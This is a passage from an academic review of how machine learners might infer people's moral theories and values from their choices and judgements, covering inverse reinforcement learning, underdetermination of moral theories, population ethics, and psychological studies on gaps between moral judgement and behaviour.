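where *r(o)* is how much she values it for its own sake, and the impact on *x*<sub>i</sub> is the difference that she believes *o* would make to the expected value from *x*<sub>i</sub>. Suppose a woman called Miriam counts having the flu as −10 and being well as 0. If she believes that a vaccine would cut her risk from 20% to 4%, vaccination is worth 0.16 × 10 = 1.6 to her, even if she sees nothing good in it for its own sake.

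Moral views often support one another too. If someone thinks lying is wrong because it manipulates people, we can guess what she thinks of manipulative advertising without having seen her judge any. A learner that expects such connections can give less weight to theories that fit her acts one by one but have no common basis. Hong and colleagues' guarantee might then apply if a few basic values determine all of someone's verdicts.

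De Font-Reaulx thinks that IRL has neglected these connections, and that an IRL learner who saw Miriam choose a vaccine might conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding. This is a little unfair to IRL, because *Q\** counts the consequences of an action, so a learner whose model of the world includes the flu can infer that Miriam wants to avoid it. But his proposal does add to IRL by using the person's own beliefs about what causes what, and by extending to outcomes that she has never had a chance to seek or avoid.

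Relying on beliefs is also a weakness. A value of 1.6 for the vaccine fits someone who values the flu at −20 and thinks the vaccine lowers her risk by only eight percentage points. A learner that is wrong about Miriam's beliefs will be wrong about how much she minds the flu, and about every other value it derives from that one.

One such error can produce an entire false moral theory. Suppose a woman refuses to give to charity because she believes charities waste the money. A learner that assumes she thinks charities work well will infer that she cares little about strangers. It may then infer that she would not mind cuts to famine relief or the closure of a refugee hospital. These conclusions support one another, so a learner that checks for coherence will not detect the error.

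Correcting the learner's model of the woman's beliefs leaves one more question. De Font-Reaulx raises it with the example of a smoker who wrongly thinks that smoking will hardly affect his health, and leaves open whether a machine should help him smoke or act on what he would want if he knew the risks. If the woman is wrong about charities, her verdict is that giving to them is optional, but her principle may be that we must help wherever help works. Someone who wanted to act on her morality would have to choose between her verdict and her principle.

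## Whether theories that give the same verdicts can be told apart

Even if a learner overcame every difficulty so far and knew exactly which acts a woman considers permissible in every situation, it might still not know her moral theory, because different theories can yield the same verdicts for different reasons. The views above differ on how much this matters. Someone who fits moral theories to intuitions, as Hanson and Beckstead do, may think little is left to discover once the verdicts are right. But Armstrong and Mindermann's absurd pairs also fit all the evidence, and nobody would want a machine to act on them.

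### What matters and how it matters

Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, represent a moral theory by two parameters. One specifies which properties of the options matter in a given context, and the other specifies how they matter by ranking sets of properties according to which outweigh which.

A context *K* is a situation in which someone has to choose from a set of options, written [*K*]. The function *N* assigns to each context the properties that matter there, and *N(x, K)* is the set of those properties that option *x* has. The weighing relation ⪰ compares such sets. An option is permissible if its relevant properties weigh at least as much as those of every option available:

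$$\text{Right}(K) = \{x \in [K] : N(x,K) \succeq N(y,K) \text{ for every } y \in [K]\}.$$

Dietrich and List call a theory's verdicts across all contexts its deontic content.

One of their examples comes from the economist Amartya Sen. A polite dinner guest never takes the biggest slice of cake. If her host offers a big, a medium and a small slice, she may take the medium or the small one. If the big slice is gone, the medium slice is the biggest, so she may take only the small one. No single ranking of the slices gives both verdicts, because the medium and small slices would have to tie in the first case and the small one would have to rank higher in the second. The two parameters can give both. The only property that matters is politeness, which a slice has if it is not the biggest on offer, and having this property outweighs lacking it.

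A learner that looked for a reward attached to each slice could never find this theory, however many dinners it watched. To find it, the learner would have to include the other slices on the plate in its description of each choice.

### Several theories behind one set of verdicts

Ethical egoism is the theory that everyone should do what is best for themselves. Dietrich and List represent it in two ways. In the first, what matters depends on who is choosing, so Ann's welfare matters when Ann chooses and Ben's matters when Ben does. In the second, the same thing matters for everyone, namely the chooser's own welfare. Both versions permit exactly the same acts. Dietrich and List call this the underdetermination of moral theory by deontic content.

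They prove that whenever a theory in their format makes different properties matter in different contexts, another theory gives the same verdicts but makes the same properties matter in every context. Suppose a woman takes off her shoes in some countries and keeps them on in others. She may think that shoes matter morally in some places and not in others, or that following her host's customs matters everywhere. We cannot tell from her verdicts about shoes which she thinks.

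If any property may count as morally relevant, the format can represent every possible set of verdicts. It can do so by using properties such as "being option *x* in context *K*", which only one option in one context can have, and ranking them so that the permitted option always ranks highest. Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy planner used the same method, with a reward for exactly what the person did. Dietrich and List reply that one must decide, at least provisionally, which properties could be morally relevant before asking which theories fit. Like Armstrong and Mindermann's, this normative assumption has to come from somewhere other than the verdicts.

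Given such a commitment, verdicts do reveal some features of a theory. The dinner guest's verdicts show that she cares about something besides the slice she ends up with. In other cases, a person's verdicts show that she weighs several properties, because no single admissible property would account for all of them.

### Recasting theories as rankings of outcomes

Consequentialism is the view that an act is right if and only if no alternative has a better outcome. Some philosophers think they can "consequentialize" any plausible rival, which means constructing a consequentialist theory with the same verdicts. James Dreier gave the basic recipe in 1993, which is to count whatever matters under the rival theory as part of the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies this to the view that acts are right when they accord with God's will, which is that we keep the Ten Commandments.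 In the consequentialist version, one outcome outranks another if and only if the agent keeps the commandments in the first and breaks one in the second.

The recipe needs an extra step when a duty concerns the agent's own conduct. Suppose Ann can either keep a promise or break it and enable Ben to keep two of his. Many people think she must keep hers, but if outcomes are ranked by the number of promises kept, she must break it. Giving Ann's promise a weight of three would correct this, but then Ben would have to break two promises whenever that enabled Ann to keep one. Consequentializers therefore give each person a separate ranking, in which that person's own breaches are especially bad. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* (Schroeder, 2017) describes the extreme case, in which an absolute ban on lying becomes an infinite disvalue that each person assigns to her own lies.

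If this always worked, a learner could assume that every morality ranks outcomes and never be wrong about a verdict. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, argues that it does not always work. Brown defines a theory as consequentialist if its permissible options are always the top-ranked ones in exactly one complete ranking of possible worlds, and proves that this is equivalent to three conditions:

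| Condition | What it requires | A theory that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent neutrality | Two people with the same alternatives have the same permissible ones | Each person must avoid violating rights herself, even to prevent more violations by others |
| No moral dilemmas | Every choice includes a permissible option | Violating a right is always wrong, and sometimes every option violates one |
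| Dominance | If *x* is right and *y* is wrong in one choice, *y* is wrong in every choice that includes *x* | An option is right if its total welfare is at least 80% of the best available |

The last theory is a version of satisficing, on which people must do well enough rather than as well as possible. Suppose the options have total welfare of 100, 80 and 120. The threshold is 96, so the option worth 100 is right and the one worth 80 is wrong. If the 120 is replaced with a 60, the threshold falls to 80 and the option worth 80 becomes right too, although the one worth 100 is still available. This breaks dominance, as does Sen's dinner guest example, in which the medium slice is wrong when the only alternative is the small one but right when a big slice is also available.

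A learner can therefore check whether a woman's verdicts violate dominance. If they do, her theory cannot be a fixed ranking of the options. One can still restore a ranking by including all of an option's alternatives in its description, but Dietrich and List point out that each option then occurs in only one context and the ranking merely repeats the verdicts. Such a ranking would not help a learner predict her next choice.

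Brown also rejects the separate rankings for Ann and Ben. One could combine them into a single ranking of worlds as seen by particular people, but Brown requires exactly one such ranking, and many fit the verdicts equally well because Ann never has to choose between a world as she sees it and a world as Ben sees it. This objection depends on wanting "the good" to name a single thing. Someone who studies rewards would call the ambiguity harmless, because no choice depends on it. In *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*, Howard disputes the conclusion in another way, arguing that a consequentialist theory on which value is the same for everyone can include duties like Ann's.

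### Whether the remaining differences are real

Even where consequentializing succeeds, it is unclear what it achieves. Brown compares it to hiring someone to paint a red house blue, only for them to build a blue replica next door instead. Likewise, a consequentialist copy of Kant's theory does not make Kant a consequentialist. Brown suggests that consequentializers can avoid this problem by letting "the good" mean whatever we ought to maximise, so that any theory with the right pattern of verdicts counts as consequentialist.

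Baumann (2025) thinks this is incomplete, because a moral theory also explains what makes acts right. *The Underdetermination of Moral Theories* compares moral theories with scientific ones. Two scientific theories can predict the same observations and still make incompatible claims about the hidden structure of the world. In ethics, judgements about particular cases take the place of observations, and Baumann argues that two moral theories can fit all of these judgements while giving incompatible explanations of them. The problem would remain even if everyone agreed about every case and nobody made a mistake.

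His evidence includes Derek Parfit's argument that the best versions of three rival traditions accept the same principles. He also relies on consequentializing and on its reverse, "deontologizing", which he develops in the chapter *Going Algorithmic*. To deontologize a consequentialist theory, one lists its verdicts as commands and gives a different explanation for them. For example, a follower of Kant could accept every verdict of utilitarianism by claiming that we treat humanity as an end in itself if and only if we give everyone's interests equal consideration in maximising total utility.

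Dreier answers this kind of argument by saying that theories with the same verdicts are the same theory in different notation, just as 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit are the same temperature. He suspects that calling an outcome good adds nothing to the claim that we should choose it. If so, a consequentialist who copies a rival's verdicts no longer disagrees with the rival.

Baumann answers that explanations have a direction. Even if the acts that treat people as ends are necessarily the acts with the best outcomes, one theorist thinks they are right because they treat people as ends, and the other thinks they are right because of their outcomes. Schroeder gives a clearer example. Frances Kamm bases the ban on harming people on their inviolability, a moral status that nobody's actions can add to or take away. A consequentialist theory with the same verdicts would base the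 ban on how bad it is when someone violates a person, so someone who held it would care about something different. Baumann regards this case against Dreier as tentative, and the dispute depends partly on what "good" means.

The Kamm example seems to show a real difference, but many pairs of theories are more like Celsius and Fahrenheit, two ways of stating the same temperatures. If Ann accepted one of Dietrich and List's two versions of egoism and Ben accepted the other, it is hard to see what they would disagree about. Baumann also leaves open whether the copying always works, and acknowledges that deontologizing may produce something more like what the philosopher Shelly Kagan called a shopping list than a theory. A preference for simplicity would count heavily against such a list, so the underdetermination matters most when both theories are simple.

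Baumann uses these results to make a sceptical argument against moral realism. If even a complete set of correct judgements fits rival explanations equally well, we may be unable to know which explanation is true. One response he considers is modelled on Bas van Fraassen's view that a scientific theory need only fit the observations. Choosing between explanations is harder for the correct morality than for the morality someone holds. Kamm, for example, has written down her reasons, and a learner can use this as evidence about her, subject to the usual doubts about sincerity and self-knowledge. No comparable record exists of why acts are really right.

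### Agreement in every case and agreement so far

The rival theories Baumann discusses agree about every possible act, including acts that nobody will ever have the chance to perform, while other theories agree only about the cases that have come up. Reward functions can be ambiguous in both ways. Doubling every reward, or adding potential shaping, preserves the ranking of policies in any environment with the same discount factor. Other changes preserve the ranking only where the learner gathered its data. For example, Skalse and Abate note that one can change a reward function arbitrarily on steps that have probability zero without changing how it ranks policies.

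Suppose a man walks past a locked garden every day. One reward function gives him 10 points for entering it, and another takes away 10. While the gate is locked, both functions rank everything he could do in the same order. Once the gate is unlocked, a helper using the first function will send him in, and a helper using the second will steer him past.

Theories that agree in every possible case are like the doubled rewards. A machine acting on one would never do anything the other forbade, whatever happened to the world. Theories that agree only in the observed cases are like the two rewards for the garden, because a new technology or an unusual decision can produce a case where they disagree.

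The line between the two kinds depends on which cases count as possible. Brown includes choices that nobody could face, such as the choice never to have existed. He concedes that if only realistic choices counted, two people might never have the same alternatives, and the condition of agent neutrality would exclude nothing. Which choices are realistic also changes over time. A century ago, no parent could choose which of several embryos to implant, so two theories that differed only about that choice would have agreed in every case anyone had faced.

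### How many people there should be

Dietrich and List illustrate utilitarianism with options that distribute welfare among a fixed number of people, *n*. On the total view, we should maximise the sum of everyone's welfare, and on the average view, that sum divided by *n*. When *n* is the same for every option, dividing by it doesn't change how the options rank, so the two views always permit the same ones. They can permit different options when the number of people varies.

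| Option | People | Welfare of each | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A town builds a clinic | 1,000 | 7 | 7,000 | 7 |
| The town builds a stadium | 1,000 | 6 | 6,000 | 6 |
| A smaller future population | 10 billion | 8 | 80 billion | 8 |
| A larger future population | 15 billion | 6 | 90 billion | 6 |

Both views favour the clinic. But the total view requires the larger population and the average view requires the smaller one.

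Most everyday choices, like the one between the clinic and the stadium, leave the population fixed, at least as people think of them. Decisions about having children are an exception, though presumably few couples make them by calculating the world's total or average welfare. If a learner observes only choices with a fixed population, and expects followers of the two views to behave alike in them, its starting odds between the views will never change, however many choices it observes. Preferring the simpler theory helps little, since the average view differs from the total view only in dividing by the number of people.

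Judgements about population would separate the theories. Suppose people's judgements match their theory 80% of the time, and a woman favours the larger population in seven of ten independent cases like the one in the table. Her judgements then raise the odds of the total view by a factor of (0.8/0.2)<sup>4</sup> = 256. But if such judgements match people's theories only 55% of the time, the factor is (0.55/0.45)<sup>4</sup>, or about 2.2. The true rate may be closer to 55%, because Parfit's example of A, A+ and B shows how easily people's judgements about population contradict one another. Judgements may therefore be least reliable in the cases that separate the theories.

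A wrong behavioural model makes this worse, because it can break the tie by accident. Suppose the learner has picked up from a small survey that followers of the average view do what they think best 72% of the time in everyday choices, and followers of the total view 70% of the time. In fact both groups do so 75% of the time. The learner's figures are nearly right, but each everyday choice now shifts the odds a little, by an average factor of

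$$\left(\frac{0.72}{0.70}\right)^{0.75} \times \left(\frac{0.28}{0.30}\right)^{0.25} \approx 1.0039.$$

After a thousand choices about clinics and stadiums, the odds have moved by a factor of about 48 towards the average view, and after three thousand by more than 100,000. From these choices, the learner now assigns a probability close to 1 to the conclusion that humanity should prefer the smaller population, or at least that these people think so.

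### Verdicts, new verdicts or reasons

Whether the learner has to tell such theories apart depends on how people will use it. If the learner only has to give the right verdicts in familiar cases, any theory that fits those cases will do. For example, a town council deciding what to build can rely on either the total or the average view.

To give the right verdicts in new cases, the learner also needs evidence about cases in which the surviving theories disagree, or an assumption that favours one of them. It also matters whether the learner keeps all the theories that fit, because one that has kept both the total and the average view can report that they conflict over the larger population. If it has kept only the slightly simpler view, it will recommend a future for billions of people as confidently as it recommended the clinic.

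A machine does not need to choose between moral theories that give the same verdicts in every possible case, because it would act the same way under any of them. Someone who wants to know why acts are right still has to choose, unless Dreier is correct that the theories do not really differ. Dietrich and List think that anyone who takes moral reasons seriously should care about the difference.

Knowing people's reasons also helps a learner that studies the morality they hold, because people change their minds. Suppose two women oppose harming an innocent person to save several others. One thinks people are inviolable, and the other thinks that having caused such harm is terrible for the person who caused it. Today they agree about every case. If both became convinced that inviolability is a confused idea, the first would lose her reason for opposing the harm and might stop opposing it, while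 the second could keep her view. A learner that knew only their verdicts could not predict which of them would change her mind.

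## How far people act on the morality they hold, and what learners have assumed

Several research groups have built learners that infer moral values from behaviour. Most model people as weighing others' welfare against their own and sometimes making random errors. Psychologists have found that gaps between people's moral judgements and their behaviour are often sizeable and systematic.

### Learning what people owe each other

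Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, ask how a child could learn, from a few noisy examples, how adults weigh one person's welfare against another's. They give person *i* the utility

$$U_i = (1-\gamma_i)\,R_i + \gamma_i \sum_{j \neq i} \alpha_{ij} R_j,$$

where *R*<sub>j</sub> is the welfare of person *j*, γ<sub>i</sub> is how much *i* cares about others in general (not a discount factor here), and α<sub>ij</sub> is how much she cares about *j* in particular. She may care about *j* because they are related, belong to the same group, have a reciprocal relationship, belong to the same cooperative community, or are both human. Each reason has a weight, and α<sub>ij</sub> adds up the weights of those that apply, plus any personal attachment they leave out. A moral theory, in this account, is a set of such weights. The behavioural model is Boltzmann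 rationality.

A learner that infers a few weights can predict how someone will treat a cousin the learner has never seen. It can also learn faster by expecting people in the same group to have similar weights. In a simulation with 20 people in two groups, the learner watched 500, 1,000 or 2,000 decisions, mostly by its relatives and members of its own group. It quickly inferred their moral theories but remained unsure about the other group's. It was also slow to infer which people had reciprocal relationships, which it could not observe directly.

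Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues assume that nobody plans for the later consequences of their actions. They expect the two reciprocity principles to capture cases where giving brings someone a good reputation or a favour in return. But those principles describe people who value each other's welfare, so a shopkeeper who helps her neighbour only because he will help her back would appear to care about him.

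The error can be large. Suppose a woman gives a stranger's welfare a tenth of the weight she gives her own, and being seen to help is worth 4 to her. If her help is worth 10 to the stranger, she will help in public whenever she has to give up less than 0.1 × 10 + 4 = 5. A learner that ignores reputation will infer that she gives a stranger's welfare half the weight she gives her own. It will predict that she would make the same sacrifices when nobody is looking, though she would then give up no more than 1.

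Children who make such an error may come to hold the values they wrongly see in others. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest that children adopt the values of people they value. A child who thinks her mother cares about strangers, when her mother is actually concerned about reputation, may therefore grow up really caring about strangers.

### Onions on a bridge

Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, trained learners on the behaviour of real people. They recruited 300 adults in the United States (190 identified as White and 110 as Latino) to play a simplified version of the computer game Overcooked. Each player cooked onion soup in one half of a kitchen for 60 seconds. One half had its onions close to the stove, while the cook in the other half had to walk much further. The cook with the easier half could leave onions on a bridge between the two halves, but this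 left her less time to make soup.

Participants first played in the easier half. Unknown to them, the other cook was a computer program, which called for help whenever it passed the bridge empty-handed. Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup they delivered, and White participants shared 0.14. The difference was statistically significant, but group membership accounts for about 4% of the variation between people, by the usual calculation from the published test result.

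Oliveira and colleagues used IRL to infer a separate reward function from each group's play. The reward for the other cook having an onion was higher in the function inferred from Latino participants than in the one inferred from White participants. The researchers then used the inferred values in a new task, where a program with a regular income could give money to a poorer one. They linked the tasks by hand, treating "the other agent has an onion" as a case of "the other agent has the resource". The program with values learned from Latino participants gave money more often.

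A later part of the experiment suggests how a learner could misread reciprocity. In the second round participants played in the harder half, and half of them, chosen at random, received onions from the other cook. When they returned to the easier half, those who had received help shared about twice as many onions per soup as they had at first, while the others shared about as many as before. A learner trained only on this last round would infer that the people who had received help valued other people's welfare more, even though the two groups had been divided by chance. Those who had received help may have been returning a kindness, or may have learned from the other cook that sharing was normal in this game.

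The first round avoids that problem, since nobody had received help yet, but participants could have had other motives. Someone who habitually helps when asked would share onions with a program that kept calling. The learner would treat this as concern for the other cook and predict that the person would also give money to someone who never asked. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only behaviour, and that the outcome might change if participants earned money for each soup. They suggest checking whether Latino and White participants really differ in the donation task. Until someone does, the experiment shows that a learner can apply an inferred value to a new task, but not that the people it learned from would do the same.

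### Changing the partner

Even in a kitchen where everyone acts on stable values, a learner may not be able to tell whether a cook passes a bowl because she likes passing bowls or because she cares about her partner. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, separate the two by watching her with different partners. They give each agent in a group of *n* the reward

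$$R_i = r_i + \frac{\lambda_i}{n-1}\sum_{k \neq i} r_k,$$

where *r*<sub>i</sub> is what she wants for herself and λ<sub>i</sub> is her altruism. An agent with λ = 0 is selfish, one with λ = 1 gives the others' average reward as much weight as her own, and one with a negative λ wants to harm them.

A simplified case shows why it helps to observe someone with more than one partner. Ann's behaviour suggests that passing a bowl to Ben is worth 1 to her, and Ben values a bowl at 2. If *r* is her own enjoyment of passing bowls and λ is the weight she gives to her partner's value, then *r* + 2λ = 1, which many pairs of *r* and λ satisfy. She then works with Carl, who values a bowl at 0.5, and passing him one is worth 0.4 to her, so *r* + 0.5λ = 0.4. Together, the equations give λ = 0.4 and *r* = 0.2.

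Villin and Dimitrakakis studied agents who respond to one another with Boltzmann-like randomness. They proved that if each agent appears in two groups whose other members change the effects of her actions in sufficiently different ways, unlimited data determine everyone's altruism exactly and everyone's own rewards up to a constant. They also developed a method that assumes only that people act nearly optimally. On random three-player games, where guessing would give an error of 1, the method's error in estimating altruism was 0.024 with data from four different groups and 0.352 with data from one.

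Separating the two quantities matters for building a helpful partner. In a simulated kitchen, a rival method that did not separate them produced a partner that did not become more useful as its designers increased its altruism, and in some cases the other cook did worse. The new method learned only from cooks who were selfish or slightly hostile, yet could produce reliably kind partners.

These were all simulated agents. Villin and Dimitrakakis assume that a person is equally altruistic towards everyone, and reciprocity violates this assumption. Suppose Ann doesn't care about anyone else's welfare and doesn't enjoy passing bowls, but Ben returns favours worth 1 to her and Carl returns favours worth 0.4. The learner gets the same two equations from her behaviour, so it will again infer that λ is 0.4. Observing more partners helps only if some of them want bowls badly and never return favours.

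Habit has a different effect. If Ann passes bowls to everyone equally out of habit, the learner will infer that λ is 0 and that she enjoys passing bowls. The learner is right that she isn't acting from altruism, but wrong about what she would want if someone offered to do the job for her.

### Values that go together

*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) starts with a list of named values. Its learner first uses experts' comparisons to estimate how well each action serves each value. It then infers from a person's behaviour how much weight she gives to each value. The method assumes that people agree on what the values mean, choose rationally, and trade values off by adding up weighted scores.

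In one simulation, firefighters balanced professionalism, which includes not taking reckless risks, against saving as many people as possible. The learner recovered the weights they gave these two values to within about 0.002. In another, drivers chose routes through part of Shanghai's road network according to fuel use, comfort and speed. The learner predicted their routes almost perfectly but sometimes got the weights wrong. For example, it inferred a weight of about 15% on saving fuel for drivers who gave it none. Quick roads tended to use less fuel, so several sets of weights explained the same journeys.

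Generosity and reputation may occur together in the same way. If everyone gives in public, a learner with both on its list may be unable to determine how much each matters. If reputation is missing from the list, the learner has to attribute reputation's influence to the remaining values. For example, a firefighter who runs into a burning building to impress her colleagues will appear to put saving lives above everything else.

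Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, warn that motives missing from a model distort its estimates of the others. One of their examples comes from experiments in which someone divides a fixed sum with a stranger. Suppose the total is *S*, she keeps *x*, and *x* is more than half. Let *a* be her concern for the stranger's payoff and *b* her dislike of being ahead. Her utility is

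$$x + a(S-x) - b(2x-S) = (1-a-2b)\,x + (a+b)\,S.$$

Only the first term depends on her choice, so we can learn *a* + 2*b* from her choices, but not *a* or *b* alone. A woman who cares about others' welfare (*a* = 0.2, *b* = 0) will divide every fixed sum exactly as a woman who cares only about equality does (*a* = 0, *b* = 0.1). Their choices can differ when the total can change. If each woman has 12 and the stranger has 2, and she can change this to 11 for herself and 8 for the stranger, the first woman accepts because she loses 1 and values the stranger's gain at 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. The second woman refuses because the gap shrinks by 7, which she values at only 0.1 × 7 = 0.7.

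Stanley and colleagues therefore used choices in which the total varied, and compared 526 candidate utility functions. Most people gave a stranger's payoff some positive weight, but gave their own about nine times as much. On average, they minded being ahead more than being behind. People who had to predict these choices initially expected the opposite, so human observers also start with a wrong model of other people.

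The recipient in the game can do nothing, a design chosen to exclude reciprocity and reputation as far as possible within each round. This makes the measurements cleaner, but a learner that watches ordinary life cannot exclude these influences this way.

### People who cooperate when others do

Reciprocity is too common for a learner to treat as an exception. In a public-goods game, each player decides how much of her money to put into a common pool, which the experimenter increases and divides equally. The group does best if everyone contributes, but each player earns more by keeping her money. *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hausladen, Engel and Schubert, 2026) cites an earlier review of such experiments that classed 61% of people as conditional cooperators, whose contributions depend on what others give, and 19% as free riders, who gave nothing. A learner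 that assigns everyone a fixed concern for others therefore has the wrong kind of model for most of these people.

Hausladen and colleagues combined data from 2,938 people who made 50,390 decisions. Their learner assumes that each person has two reward functions, one cooperative and one selfish, and may switch between them from round to round. It also accounts for what the rest of the group gave. They found that 21% of people were "switchers", who kept changing between the two. Earlier studies had often put people like this in a leftover category such as "confused" or "other".

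The switchers changed intention in 39 to 48% of rounds, which Hausladen and colleagues interpret as experimentation. But someone who decided each contribution by coin toss would also switch about half the time, so it seems hard to distinguish changing values from random choice using contributions alone. Switchers made up 41% of people in seven-round games and none in 30-round games, which fits either experimentation or confusion that wears off. Economists still disagree about how much of the apparent generosity in these games comes from confusion.

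The learners would misread the three motives in different ways.

| Learner | If people give from reciprocity | If people give from habit | If people give for reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues | They value their partners' welfare | They value whoever usually receives | They belong to a community whose members value each other, or they value everyone |
| Oliveira and colleagues | They value others' having resources, and more so after receiving help | They value others' having resources | They value others' having resources |
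| Villin and Dimitrakakis | They are altruistic, if partners who gain more also repay more | They enjoy giving | They enjoy giving, or are altruistic if useful gifts earn more praise |
| Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues | They give weight to whichever listed value the gifts serve | The same | The same |
| Hausladen and colleagues | They find it rewarding to match what others give | They have a steady cooperative intention | They have a cooperative intention, which may vanish when nobody is watching |

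Most of these mistakes make people seem more concerned about others than they are. The opposite mistake is likely when people fail to do what they think they should, and psychologists have studied such failures more directly.

### What people say they would do

FeldmanHall and colleagues (2012), in *What We Say and What We Do*, gave people money and let them give some of it up to spare another person painful electric shocks. People who faced the real choice kept more of the money than people who imagined it said they would keep. In a second experiment, the more detail the researchers gave about the imagined situation, including what the participant stood to gain, the closer the answers came to real behaviour.

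A learner that relied on people's answers to the brief descriptions would infer a more demanding morality than one that watched real choices. It isn't obvious which would be closer to the truth. If people kept the money because it tempted them, their answers may show what they think they ought to do. But the second experiment suggests that people also answer differently because a short description leaves out considerations that matter to them, some of which may be moral.

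Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, tested a choice that did not involve money. Each participant stood before two cages, one holding five mice and the other holding one, and was told that the five would receive a painful shock unless the participant pressed a button within 20 seconds to send it to the single mouse. No mouse received a shock, but the participants did not know this. In the real situation 84% pressed the button, while 66% of a separate group who only read about it said they would, so the share who refused to harm one mouse to spare five was about twice as high in the hypothetical case.

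The researchers had also asked the participants who faced the real mice about standard imaginary dilemmas, such as whether to kill one person to save several. The participants' answers did not predict who would press the button. In a reply, Plunkett and Greene (2019) argued that the researchers had overlooked some evidence of a connection, and that such dilemmas are better suited to studying how people think than to predicting what they do.

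Self-interest can't explain the result with the mice, since nobody gained by pressing. If a learner assumed that the extra people who pressed had failed to live up to a ban on causing harm, it would need some other reason for the failure, such as the pressure of a countdown. The simpler reading is that some people who say they would never harm one to help five don't hold that view firmly. If so, a learner that relies on imagined cases will overestimate how many people accept an absolute rule against causing harm. It is hard to say how far this carries over from mildly harming mice to killing people.

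### Ethicists at dinner

In the survey reported in *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), ethicists held stricter views than other professors on some matters but did not clearly behave better on any. Schwitzgebel and Rust surveyed 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments about matters such as voting, giving to charity, answering students' emails and keeping in touch with one's mother, and checked some of the answers against records. The ethicists' behaviour matched their views unusually well for voting and unusually badly for charity.

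The answers about meat show that strict views can have little visible effect on behaviour. About 60% of ethicists rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. Yet 37% of ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, not much below the 45% of those other professors.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how often people eat meat when they think it is bad. Let *y* be the share of evenings on which they do so and *x* the share for everyone else, and suppose that both are the same in the two groups. Then

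$$0.6y + 0.4x = 0.37, \qquad 0.19y + 0.81x = 0.45,$$

which gives *y* ≈ 0.29 and *x* ≈ 0.49. So people who think eating meat is bad do eat less of it, but still eat it on more than one evening in four. The estimate is crude. It implies that 40% of the other philosophers, of whom 45% thought eating meat bad, should have eaten it that evening, when in fact 33% had.

Now imagine a learner that is right about people who see nothing wrong with meat, and expects them to eat it on half of all evenings, but expects those who think it bad to eat it on only one evening in ten. It watches a professor who thinks it bad and eats it on 29 evenings out of 100. The odds become

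$$\left(\frac{0.5}{0.1}\right)^{29}\left(\frac{0.5}{0.9}\right)^{71} \approx 140$$

to 1 in favour of her seeing nothing wrong with it. The learner has allowed for some weakness of will, but not enough.

Schönegger and Wagner (2019) repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. Ethicists again behaved no better on most questions, except that they held stricter views about meat and reported eating less of it. The link between belief and behaviour therefore varies with the country as well as the subject, and a learner that measured it in one country could not safely assume it was the same in another.

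Schwitzgebel has suggested that people aim to be about as good as those around them, rather than as good as their principles require. This would explain why ethicists' stricter views make so little difference to how they behave. It would also mean that a learner could not correct for professors' shortfalls by watching a whole department, because those shortfalls would depend on one another.

### Concern for rules, or reluctance to act

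Judgements about imaginary cases can mislead a learner even when people answer sincerely. In the usual dilemmas, people break a moral rule by acting and keep it by doing nothing. So someone who refuses to push a man in front of a trolley to save five people may care about the rule against killing, or may be reluctant to act.

Gawronski, Armstrong and colleagues (2017), in *Consequences, Norms, and Generalized Inaction in Moral Dilemmas*, tried to separate these explanations. They wrote four versions of each dilemma, varying whether a rule forbids or demands the action and whether the action does more good than harm or more harm than good. Their CNI model describes a person's answers by three probabilities. She follows the consequences with probability *C*. If she doesn't, she follows the rule with probability *N*. If she follows neither, she chooses inaction with probability *I*, so an *I*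 above one half means a general preference for doing nothing.

When a rule forbids an action that does more good than harm, the probability that she approves it is

$$C + (1-C)(1-N)(1-I).$$

If the action does more harm than good, the model omits the first *C*. If a rule demands the action, the model adds (1 − *C*)*N*, because following the rule then means acting.

Suppose Ann and Ben both follow the consequences 20% of the time. Ann otherwise follows the rule half the time and has no preference for inaction (*N* = 0.5, *I* = 0.5). Ben ignores rules but usually prefers to do nothing (*N* = 0, *I* = 0.75).

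| Version of the dilemma | Ann approves acting | Ben approves acting |
|---|---|---|
| A rule forbids it, and it does more good than harm | 40% | 40% |
| A rule forbids it, and it does more harm than good | 20% | 20% |
| A rule demands it, and it does more good than harm | 80% | 40% |
| A rule demands it, and it does more harm than good | 60% | 20% |

A learner cannot distinguish Ann from Ben from dilemmas with forbidden actions alone, however many it sees. If it also assumes that people who don't choose by consequences must be following rules, it will conclude that Ben is as committed to rules as Ann.

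Gawronski and colleagues used the model in eight studies. One finding was that people who had to keep something in memory while answering preferred inaction more strongly, but their concern for consequences did not reliably drop. Researchers had often taken refusals under such conditions as a sign that distraction interferes with reasoning about consequences.

Baron and Goodwin (2020), in *Consequences, Norms, and Inaction*, objected that a preference for inaction is not an alternative to concern for rules. Many people think that causing harm is worse than allowing it, and a bias towards harmful inaction may be part of why they accept rules against causing harm. On this view, a measure of rule-following that excludes the preference for inaction leaves out part of what it should measure.

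They also argued that participants may not accept the researchers' view of a dilemma. A participant may doubt that an action would save more people than it harms, or think that a different rule applies. Researchers using the CNI model could easily mistake such doubts for values, which is the same mistake as inferring someone's values while misjudging what she believes. The model measures *C* by how much more often people approve an action when it does more good than harm. Someone who cared only about consequences, but disagreed with the researchers in a fifth of the cases of each kind, would approve 80% of the supposedly beneficial actions and 20% of the supposedly harmful ones. Her *C* would be 0.6 instead of 1.

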